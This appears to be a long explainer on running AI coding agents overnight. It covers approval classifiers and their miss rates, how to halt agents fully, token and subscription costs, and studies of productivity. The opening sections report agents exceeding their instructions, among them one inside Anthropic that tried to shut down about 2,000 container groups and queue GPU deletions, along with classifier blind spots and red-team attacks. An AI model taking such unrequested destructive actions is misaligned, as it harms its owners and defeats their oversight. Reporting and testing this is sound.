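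The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and those with manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

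Anthropic also reports evidence in favour of careful human approval. In its tests, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that someone who actually checks each action would arguably be worse off with the classifier, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

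Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, later tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That test measured something different from the 52 real cases, so the drop doesn't show that the earlier problem has gone away.

Blocking too many actions is also a problem at night. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, a rate that would mean about four wrong blocks in a night with 1,000 actions. The agent usually finds another way to proceed. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to take over, or shuts down if it is running from a script with no user present. This precaution is sensible, but the developer may find little work done in the morning.

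Companies that use auto mode report frequent blocks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which sells payroll software, have had at least one blocked action since mid-May 2026. The article presents this as evidence that the classifier works, but the evidence would be more convincing with a count of how many blocked actions were dangerous.

The evidence supports asking people less often, but about more important things. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than commands, which suggests that they pay attention to some decisions. Asking less often isn't enough by itself, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a message to the owner's phone. During an overnight run, that would leave the action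 waiting until morning. A 48-hour delay on deletions is less disruptive, because the agent can keep working and the owner can still reverse a mistaken deletion the next morning.

### Finding out and stopping everything

When something goes wrong, the developer first has to find out what the agent did. An audit log is most useful if stored where the agent can't change it. After the unauthorised release, Cline compared every version published over the previous two months with its code and, for most channels, with the records of its release jobs. It found no other unauthorised version, and without those records it would have had much more trouble reassuring its users.

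A spending cap can end a run that is stuck in a loop, but it won't stop a command that takes nine seconds and costs almost nothing. Limits on actions would help more. For instance, a service could refuse to delete more than a few items an hour, or suspend an account that suddenly tries to.

Stopping an agent can be hard because work it started may continue without it. Closing a laptop ends a local loop, but not the cloud agents, scheduled runs or workers on other machines that the loop may have started. Commands already sent may also continue. In one long session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of graphics processors from running training jobs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If they had gone through, ending the agent's session might not have cancelled the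 queue.

A complete stop therefore has to pause the schedules, end every session, cancel pending operations and revoke the agent's credentials. This procedure is worth rehearsing before the first overnight run. Cline switched off its agent in half an hour, but an access token it thought it had deleted still worked eight days later.

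## What does continuous running cost?

At vendors' prices in early December 2026, one agent working without pause for a month would use about $300 to $13,000 worth of tokens, depending on the model, how much text the agent rereads and how intensively it works. A subscription can make this much cheaper, but the time a person spends checking the work can cost more than the tokens.

### Input, output and cached tokens

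Vendors charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output includes the model's thinking and tool calls as well as the text the user sees. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that a model writes one token at a time, so a 200-token response takes 200 runs of the model. Output therefore costs roughly five times as much per token as input. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

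Input tokens account for most of an agent's bill, because the harness resends the conversation at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks used, on average, about 1,200 times as many tokens as coding chat, and that input drove the cost.

Suppose a conversation starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code, and grows by 1,000 tokens at each step. The hundredth request contains 109,000 tokens, but the hundred requests together contain 5.95 million. At the ordinary Opus 5.5 price, that input costs $23.80.

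Caching makes the rereading much cheaper. The vendor keeps its processed version of the earlier text and charges less to reuse it. With Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, slightly more than ordinary input, but reading it back costs $0.20. If the agent stores each token once and reads it from the cache at every later step, the input costs $1.71 instead of $23.80.

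The saving from caching is lost if the agent waits too long between requests. Anthropic says Claude Code's cache lasts an hour by default for subscribers and five minutes for customers who pay by the token. A scheduled task sends the full conversation each time it runs, even if nothing has happened since the last check.

An idle agent can be expensive if its cache expires between checks. Suppose an Opus 5.5 session holding 200,000 tokens checks for new review comments every half hour. With a five-minute cache, which always expires before the next check, each check costs about $1, or $48 a day, even if nobody has commented. With a one-hour cache that each check renews, the cost falls to about $3.50 a day. Starting a new 10,000-token session for every check would cost about $2.40 a day, and an agent that runs only when a comment arrives would cost nothing while it waits.

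Retries cost money in a similar way. The failed attempt and its error messages stay in the conversation, so the developer pays for the agent to reread them at every later step. A Ralph loop avoids this by starting new sessions, but each one has to read the notes and source files again. Running agents in teams costs even more. Anthropic estimates that teams in Claude Code use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the members work in plan mode, where they propose an approach before changing anything.

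### The price of a nonstop month

Choi's 25-hour Codex run used about 13 million tokens, or 520,000 an hour. At that rate, an agent running for all 720 hours of a 30-day month would use about 374 million. The price depends on how many of those tokens are input, output or cached, so the table assumes a split:

- 95% of the tokens are input and 5% are output.
- With caching, the agent reads 90% of the input from the cache and stores the other 10% at the price for the shortest available time.
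- The customer pays standard rates, with no charge for machines or extra tools.

The prices come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Month without caching | Month with caching |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $899 | $308 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1,797 | $616 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $3,594 | $1,233 |
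| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $3,594 | $1,169 |

The estimated cost depends heavily on what share of the tokens is output. With caching, the month would cost $327 on Opus 5.5 if output made up 1% of the tokens and $978 if it made up 10%. Choi used an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and a newer one might need more or fewer tokens for the same work.

The total of 13 million tokens may also leave out most of the text the agent reread from the cache. If the conversation averaged 100,000 tokens, 13 million would cover only 130 requests in 25 hours, or one every eleven and a half minutes. That is very slow for an agent that is constantly editing and testing. If the agent made one request a minute and the total excluded the cached text, a month with Opus 5.5 would cost about $3,000 with caching and about $19,000 without it.

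A measured run suggests that the higher estimates are realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had Claude Opus 4.7 rebuild a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines without access to the original code. The run took 14 hours and cost $251, or about $18 an hour. Running continuously for a month at that rate would cost about $12,900. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job, though it cautions that the program may have been in the model's training data.

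Vendors offer discounts to customers who can wait, but these are hard to use for an overnight agent. Anthropic halves the price of work submitted in batches, but not for the agents it hosts. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests if the customer allows two hours, and 40% off for eight hours. With waits that long, an agent that needs each answer before it can run the next command could complete only a few steps in a night.

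Prices per token have fallen quickly. The month that costs $616 with Opus 5.5 would cost about $2,550 with the older Claude Opus 4.1, which is still listed at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the newest top model costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, for both input and output. Agents can still cost more in total if people use them for longer or give them harder work.

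### From flat subscriptions to metered use

A flat monthly price works for a vendor if most customers use much less than the heaviest ones do. Agents that run all night make that pricing harder to sustain. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, starting on 28 August, on top of its existing five-hour limits. VentureBeat quoted an email in which Anthropic said that customers "running Claude 24/7 in the background" were affecting capacity for everyone. The company also blamed people who shared accounts or resold access. It cited one user on a $200 plan who had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage.

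Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 5% of users. Most customers on its largest plan at the time could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model, or 24 to 40 hours with the stronger Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so a customer could keep at least one Sonnet agent running nonstop, but an Opus agent would use up the weekly allowance in a day or two.

In 2026 vendors began to charge more directly for the tokens people used. GitHub (2026) moved its Copilot plans to usage-based billing on 1 June. Until then, a short question and an agent session of several hours could cost a user the same amount, and GitHub absorbed much of the extra cost. The monthly prices stayed the same, but each plan now includes credits to spend at the listed token rates. The $10 Pro plan includes $10 of credits and the $39 Pro+ plan includes $39. At the rates estimated above for Opus models, $39 would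 pay for between two hours and two days of nonstop work.

Copilot plans still include code completions, which do not use credits. But GitHub no longer lets customers continue on a cheaper model after using up their allowance, so an overnight agent may stop when the credits run out unless its owner has agreed to pay for more. Companies can set budgets for individual users, and employees can share unused credits.

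OpenAI began moving Codex from per-message to per-token charges on 2 April 2026, according to *How Much Does Codex Cost?* (2026), a guide on a personal blog. Personal plans still include an allowance, and OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* explains that customers who use it up can buy credits, which Codex uses at set rates per million tokens. Morph, which sells AI coding tools, reports that the Plus plan has had both a five-hour and a weekly limit since 25 August. The Pro plans, at $100, $200 and $500 a month, have larger allowances and no five-hour limit.

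Anthropic has kept more of the flat-price model. It announced changes to how it treats scripted use, which is how many people run overnight loops, but paused them on 15 June. Scripted use still counts towards a subscription's ordinary limits (Anthropic, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, 2026). Since October, some plans have also included monthly credits for token-priced use.

Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes the limits now in force on its $100-a-month plan:

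- a five-hour limit
- a weekly limit across all models
- a separate weekly limit for Fable, its most expensive family of generally available models

Anthropic says customers can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable. It describes the Max allowance as five times that of the cheaper Pro plan, but that description doesn't give hours or tokens, so a buyer can't easily calculate how many nights of work it covers. Limits can also change during a project. Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% from 13 May to 31 August 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026).

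A subscriber who goes over the limit can keep an agent working by buying usage credits, which are charged by the token. Claude Code's cache then lasts five minutes instead of an hour, unless the user changes a setting. A loop that checks for work every half hour could therefore become much more expensive, because the cache would expire between checks.

### What companies spend

Most developers spend far less than a nonstop agent would cost. Anthropic reports that companies using Claude Code spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day (a day the developer uses it), and $150 to $250 per developer per month. 90% of users stay below $30 per active day. These averages include both people who ask a few questions and people who run several agents, and Anthropic warns that automation makes costs vary widely.

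An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave an average of $6 a day, with 90% of users below $12. *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the figure on 15 April 2026. A spokesperson told Rojas that no price or product had changed and that the new figure reflected real usage.

Rojas says the $6 figure was only weeks old when Anthropic replaced it, but the data behind it may have been much older. The monthly estimate in the earlier guidance was based on Sonnet 4, which customers were already using in July 2025, so the rise may have taken most of a year. Customers may also have switched to more expensive models, so a doubled bill doesn't necessarily mean twice as much work.

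Saran (2026), in *Gartner*, reports the research firm Gartner's forecast that AI coding agents will cost more than human developers. The article's summary makes a weaker claim, that costs may rise significantly if companies overuse the tools.

OpenAI assumed that an engineer at Asana costs $300,000 a year, or $25,000 a month. The highest monthly average that Anthropic reports for Claude Code is 1% of that, so typical use would have to increase a hundredfold for the forecast to come true. The gap is much smaller for the heaviest users. Two agents running nonstop at the cost of Epoch AI's run would use about $25,800 worth of tokens a month. The heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI get about 71 hours of agent work a day, which would cost about $1,270 at the same rate, compared with about $1,200 per working day for the engineer.

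This comparison assumes that every agent works as intensively as Epoch AI's did and that its owner pays list prices. It also doesn't show whether the agents produce as much as the engineer does.

### Failed runs and unused tools

Some of the spending goes to failed work. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 bug-fixing tasks from six software repositories. The agent failed on ten of them, or 17%, but those ten accounted for 32% of the spending. On average, a failed task cost more than twice as much as a successful one.

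In these runs, 51% of the spending came after an agent had hit the same error a second time, but more than half of that money went to runs that later succeeded. Stopping every agent at its first repeated error would have ended 36 of the 50 successful runs before they finished.

A fixed limit on turns, which Li and colleagues count as steps of the agent's loop, isn't much better. In one repository, failed runs took 45 turns and successful ones took 20, so a limit could have separated many of the failures from the successes. In another, the figures were closer, at 36 and 31.

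The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, also found waste in successful runs. The harness sent descriptions of 23 tools to the model at every step, but the agent never used 16 of them. It also kept rediscovering the same practical facts, such as how to run a project's tests. Once it had completed five tasks in a repository, about 30% of its tool calls repeated something from an earlier task there.

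Their program, TokenEconomizer, runs alongside an existing agent and tries to reduce all three kinds of waste:

- It gives the agent short practical notes that have proved correct on several earlier tasks, and drops notes that later turn out to be wrong.
- It hides tools the agent doesn't use, but brings them all back from time to time in case it has hidden a useful one.
- It sets an expected maximum length for each task, based on the longer successful runs in the same repository. If a run goes past this or shows repeated errors, a model judges whether it is stuck. The program first suggests a different approach and stops the run only if the problem continues.

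Li and colleagues tested TokenEconomizer on 277 tasks with five combinations of agent and model. It reduced average costs by 18.4% to 30.9%, after including its own cost. The share of tasks solved rose slightly in four combinations and fell by one percentage point in the other.

With Claude Code, hiding tools saved more than any other single measure, 13% to 18%. Dealing with stuck runs saved only 5% to 7%, although failures accounted for nearly a third of spending in the first 60 tasks. A program can't recover what the agent spends before the run is clearly failing.

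TokenEconomizer needs time to learn. In five of the six repositories it cost more than the ordinary agent at first, but it was cheaper in all of them by the sixth task. It is therefore better suited to nightly work on the same repository than to a single large job. It also had an advantage in the experiment, where it could use the benchmark's hidden tests to determine which earlier tasks had succeeded. An overnight set-up would have to rely on its own tests or wait for a person to accept the work.

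Simpler measures saved money less reliably. A tool that shortens the output of commands raised costs in 12 of the 30 combinations of repository and agent, and a map of the codebase raised them in 15. Low reasoning effort, which makes the model think less before acting, cut costs by 31% to 46%, but the share of tasks solved fell by 4 to 10 percentage points.

Careful task descriptions can also lower costs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that they substantially reduced token use on some coding tasks. It also describes a cheap way to predict a new task's cost. Such predictions are likely to be rough, because *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that costs varied widely between repeated runs of the same task, especially for expensive tasks. A spending limit based on the average cost would stop many runs that were going well.

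### Machines, CI and reviewers' time

An agent in the cloud also needs a computer. Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour that an agent it hosts is working, or about $58 for a nonstop month. OpenAI charges by memory. At its listed rates, a 4 GB container would cost about $259 a month and a 16 GB container about $1,037. The larger container would cost more than the tokens in the cheaper rows of the table above.

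Every proposed change also uses CI time. If an agent submits 20 changes a night and each needs 15 minutes of tests, CI runs for 150 hours a month, plus further runs when checks fail. AI code review can add charges for both tokens and CI time. Each GitHub Copilot review, for example, uses token credits and minutes on GitHub's test machines.

People's time is often the largest cost. An engineer on $300,000 a year costs about $150 an hour, so a ten-minute review costs $25. At that pace, reviewing the 36 pull requests from Holloran's November run would cost $900. An agent would use only about $180 worth of tokens in a ten-hour night, even at Epoch AI's rate. A company has to pay for review time, though a developer working on a side project in the evening may not count it as a cost.

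### Cost per merged pull request

Token prices don't show what a finished change costs, so some teams divide their spending on agents by the number of pull requests they merge. This figure includes the money spent on failed attempts. A course at UT Austin similarly teaches students that a cheaper AI code review request doesn't save money if its result fails the quality check, because someone then has to pay for the rework.

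For example, a cheap model might cost $1 per attempt and produce a change worth merging one time in five, while a stronger model costs $3 and succeeds three times in four. Each merged change then costs $5 in tokens with the cheap model and $4 with the stronger one. If a person paid $150 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing every attempt, the totals rise to $130 and about $37. In this example, the choice of model matters mainly because it determines how many bad changes people have to read.

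Leaving out people's time can make a poor choice look good. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 44% less per task at low effort than at high effort, and about 36% less per solved task. But it failed about 30 of every 100 tasks at low effort, compared with about 20 at high effort. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each extra failure without solving the task, low effort saves money overall only when a task costs more than about $6 at high effort.

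The measure also treats all pull requests alike, whether they fix a typo or add a payment system, so a team can lower its figure by giving agents easier work or splitting changes into smaller pieces. Asana's $12,000 migration cost about $4 for each of roughly 3,000 test files, but that is little help in estimating the cost of an unfamiliar feature. Merging more changes without human review also lowers the figure, even if the code is bad.

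A merged change can also turn out to be faulty. If an agent spends $4 on a feature with a serious bug and another $4 on a pull request that fixes it, the cost per merged pull request is still $4, but the team has paid $8 for one working feature.

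## Do teams deliver more working software this way?

Developers who use coding agents write far more code, but studies covering many companies find that only a small part of the increase reaches users as finished software. None of these studies separates overnight runs from other agent work.

### Trials that took AI away

In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks of an hour or two from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed AI had saved them time, and their estimates of its effect were too high by about 40 percentage points.

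METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) published its results in February:

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| :- | :- | :- |
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

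Both of the later intervals include zero effect, and METR calls the data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided including tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

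Leaving out tasks like these can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will find no effect.

Time was also hard to measure in the second trial, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. An overnight job might take an agent eight hours but need only 20 minutes of the developer's time. Counting the eight hours could make AI look slower than a person, while counting only the 20 minutes leaves out the wait for the result.

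METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than its figures show. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. Like any reanalysis, it could not include the tasks that developers withheld from the experiment.

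The first trial's result was also less certain than its headline suggested. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if repeated trials varied as much as medical and economic trials do, the probability of a slowdown would be only 66% to 79%, even with the AI tools of early 2025.

### Faster at what?

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold relative to the time the staff were active. The person with the largest saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5.

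METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff became, because people use agents on tasks they expect agents to do well, and sometimes on work they would otherwise have skipped. For one staff member, work that would have been skipped made up about 47% of the estimated human time in a sample of eight pull requests.

In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures that can differ because of this extra work: the speed-up on tasks people would have done anyway, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. If an agent builds a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 20, the speed-up on that task is twentyfold, but the gain in value is close to zero if hardly anyone needs the dashboard.

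When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the gain in value were between 1.4-fold and twofold. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR also examined seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In another case, agents appeared to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought "more output" described it better than "more value".

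METR's newest design compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covers only one task, and it can't show how much time either model saves over working by hand. But measuring active human time rather than elapsed time suits agents that work while their users do something else.

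### What companies count

Cursor said in February 2026 that cloud agents had created 35% of the pull requests it merged internally. Daily News' *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated by Cloud* gives a later figure of 56%, up from 10% in December. Truell defines these agents as "operating autonomously" on their own virtual machines. The figures therefore exclude agents on developers' laptops but include jobs that a person started and later corrected.

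Agents' share of merged pull requests can rise whether or not the total does. Suppose Cursor merged 100 pull requests a week in February, 35 from cloud agents and 65 from people. If the total stayed at 100, an agent share of 56% would mean that agents had taken over 21 pull requests that people used to make. If people continued to make 65, agents would have to make about 83, and the total would rise by almost half. Even then, the agents might be splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

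The share also leaves out failed attempts. On public GitHub, 64.6% of the pull requests that Cursor's background agent opened between 22 June and 16 August were merged, according to Amplifying (2026). About 166,000 were not, and people must have spent time reading some of them. The share also gives trivial and important changes equal weight, as does cost per merged pull request.

The chip maker AMD counts resolved issues, which is closer to what users notice. Agents resolved 6% of reported issues in its Radeon Software eXperience product in October 2025 and 75% in June 2026, according to *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*. The digest doesn't cover how much human help those issues needed, how many came back, or whether AMD resolved them any sooner. The remaining 25% could still account for most of the time spent resolving issues.

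AMD also reports a 30% gain in productivity, a year ahead of its target. If that means 30% more output from the same hours, the same work now takes 23% less time. Agents' share of the issues in one product is therefore a poor measure of the whole company's gain. In AMD's *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* (2026), its chief technology officer sets a goal of tenfold improvement and describes an agent workflow that took a day to solve a chip-design problem that had been under investigation for weeks. The article also promotes a partnership in which Anthropic plans to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's processors.

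Outsiders can rarely check such figures. METR's evaluators had unusual access to Anthropic's data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

### More code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many of the people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The gains shrink at each step from writing code to releasing a product:

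| Measure | Level after adopting completion, local agents and autonomous agents (before = 1) |
| :- | -: |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Autonomous agents, whose use is most like running an agent overnight, raised commits from about 2.4 to 2.8 times the original level. They added less to releases, which rose 30% in total. Local agents had already raised releases by 20%, so autonomous agents can account for no more than about ten percentage points of the increase.

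Developers choose when to adopt a tool and may do so just as they start a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same test on coding tools without AI, but only a randomised trial could rule it out.

They also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data don't cover software that companies build for their own staff or sell to other businesses, where much of the benefit could be.

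In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used Jellyfish's records from 718 companies up to March 2026 to compare companies that adopted agents early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because the averages include employees who rarely use the tools.

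The number of resolved issues, which usually close only when the code is live, did not increase significantly. Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also found no sign that issues had become bigger, which would have hidden an increase in output. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Of all the cross-company studies, this one comes closest to measuring working software, though it doesn't cover the models released since March.

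An earlier analysis suggests the same. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged pull requests with AI assistants, while delivery across the organisation stayed flat. If both increases describe the same developers, they merged about 64% more pull requests per completed task. Faros AI sells tools for measuring engineering work, so it benefits when companies doubt their current measurements.

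### Failures and rework

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys developers about how quickly their teams deliver changes and how often those changes go wrong. In 2024 it found that teams using more AI delivered less. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that they now delivered more, but their delivery was still less stable. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, highlights both 2025 findings. The correlation between AI use and instability could arise partly because teams in a hurry use more AI.

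*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post on a later DORA report, reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. Both figures could describe the same totals only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, so they probably come from different samples or ways of averaging.

The report's model also assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. If a team goes from 100 changes a month to 130, its successful changes rise from 95 to about 122, or 29%, while its failures rise from 5 to about 8, or 56%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does. On a hobby site the harm may be trivial, but three more outages a month could cost a bank more than it gains from 27 extra successful changes.

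Some damage builds up without causing an immediate failure. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared open-source projects that had adopted agents with similar ones that hadn't. In the projects with agents, warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 18%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39%. These increases lasted even where the gain in speed faded.

Preparation seems to limit the decline in code quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) graded projects on how developed their practices for working with AI were, such as keeping instructions for agents in the repository. After projects adopted agents, code quality kept getting worse in the lowest grade, while in higher grades it dipped and then levelled off. Projects in the top grade, which use orchestrated agents, were a partial exception. Their code didn't become significantly more complex, but duplicated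 lines rose by 31%. Better-run projects may also have other advantages that don't come from instruction files.

Other results favour agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that developers in public repositories later reverted (undid) 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for human ones. Agents' code overall was also less likely to contain signs of a security weakness, such as a password written into the program. Codex's low revert rate may partly reflect the lenient projects it often works on, which may rarely undo anything. A low revert rate also doesn't rule out code that is a little harder to follow, because developers tend to revert only changes that break something.

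### Why faster coding has a limit

Suppose a feature takes ten working days to deliver. Coding takes three, and the other seven go on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If an agent does the coding instantly, the feature still takes seven days. Delivery is then about 1.4 times as fast (10 ÷ 7), which is the most that faster coding alone can achieve. Doubling the speed of coding cuts the total to 8.5 days, making delivery about 18% faster. If the agent's code then needs an extra day and a half of review, the feature takes ten days again.

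Amdahl's law applies the same reasoning to computers that speed up one part of a calculation. Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, uses it to explain why companies see so little benefit from AI. Faster coding could make delivery at most 1.33 times as fast if coding takes 25% of delivery time, and at most twice as fast if it takes 50%.

Running ten agents at once doesn't remove the limit on delivery if each feature still needs seven days of someone's work. But some of those seven days may be spent waiting. If CI fails at six in the evening and an agent fixes the code by morning, the team delivers the feature a day sooner, even though nobody writes code faster.

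Demirer and colleagues estimate how strongly human work limits the gains. They use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Their estimate is 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. A simplified version of the model with one stage, using the 30% from the example, looks like this:

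Output = (0.3 × code⁻³ + 0.7 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human work both start at 1, so output does too. With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Doubling the code raises output by 11%, and unlimited code raises it by only 13%. That is well below the 43% from Amdahl's law because this version assumes that nobody uses the time they save on coding to do more of the other work.

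### When agents do the rest as well

Delivery could get faster still if agents also took on other stages. If they halved the remaining seven days, the feature would take three and a half days, and delivery would be almost three times as fast. The vendor guide *Background Agents and the Self-Driving Codebase* acknowledges that faster coding left most organisations' delivery times unchanged, and argues that background agents should therefore work on every stage.

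LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases, says it has done this. Its *Entering the AI software factory era* describes agents handling pull requests, reviews, gradual releases and clean-up, and reports that the company ships three times as much code as it did three months earlier. In the GitHub study, the amount of code grew faster than any other measure but was the weakest indicator of releases, so the gain for customers could be much smaller than threefold. OpenAI's harness engineering project is a more detailed example of agents reviewing and merging their own work, but it had no comparison team either.

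Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. But some of the work will be hard to hand over. A company can have an agent test whether a discount is calculated correctly, but someone still has to decide whether to offer it.

Delivery speed also doesn't measure work that nobody would have started without agents. Suppose an idea has a one in five chance of working and would be worth $2,000 if it did, or $400 on average. If trying it by hand costs $1,000, a sensible team won't do it. If an agent can try it overnight for $50 and a person's time to judge the result costs $100, the team gains $250 on average, even though four in five attempts produce nothing.

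Asana had put off its test migration for years because it meant rewriting the tests, according to *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*. AMD took on a more ambitious project. LinearB reports that the team behind ROCm, AMD's software for running AI on its chips, built a job scheduler in a week to replace Slurm, which large computing centres have used for 20 years. Agents watched issues and pull requests and worked on them overnight. A week is impressively fast for such a tool, but it takes months of heavy use to show how well a scheduler works.

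Making many inexpensive attempts is worthwhile only if people can reject the bad ones quickly. In the example, if judging each result cost $400 in time instead of $100, the average gain of $250 would become a loss of $50. Use of new apps has stayed flat, which suggests that many of these attempts find no users, though those figures wouldn't capture a tool that saves one team an hour a week.

### How to test overnight agents

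A trial could let every team use agents during the day and randomly assign some of them to run agents overnight as well. Fewer developers would refuse to take part, since nobody would have to give up AI. Each assignment should last several weeks, because if teams switched every night, the reviews left over from Monday's run would slow Tuesday's work and distort the comparison.

Each team would list its planned work, including shelved ideas, and estimate its value before learning which group it was in. The trial would then need to record:

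- all the hours people spend, including writing instructions, reviewing, repairing and maintaining the set-up
- which fixes and features are live and still working after, say, three months
- failures, reverted changes and later rework
- the full cost of tokens and machines, including runs that produced nothing
- how useful the results turned out to be, as judged by people who don't know which group produced them

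*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheaper approach, which is to give engineers the same set of tasks whenever a new model appears. It estimates that 50 tasks averaging an hour each would cost about $10,000 per model. Such tests could track progress between models, but one-hour tasks reveal little about overnight runs or about how hard the resulting code is to maintain.

A trial of real work would need about 8,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 6%. It would need more if changes from the same team tend to fail together. At the rate Spotify was merging its agent's pull requests in March 2026, reaching 16,000 changes across both groups would take more than five months.

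## What does it do to the developer's working day?

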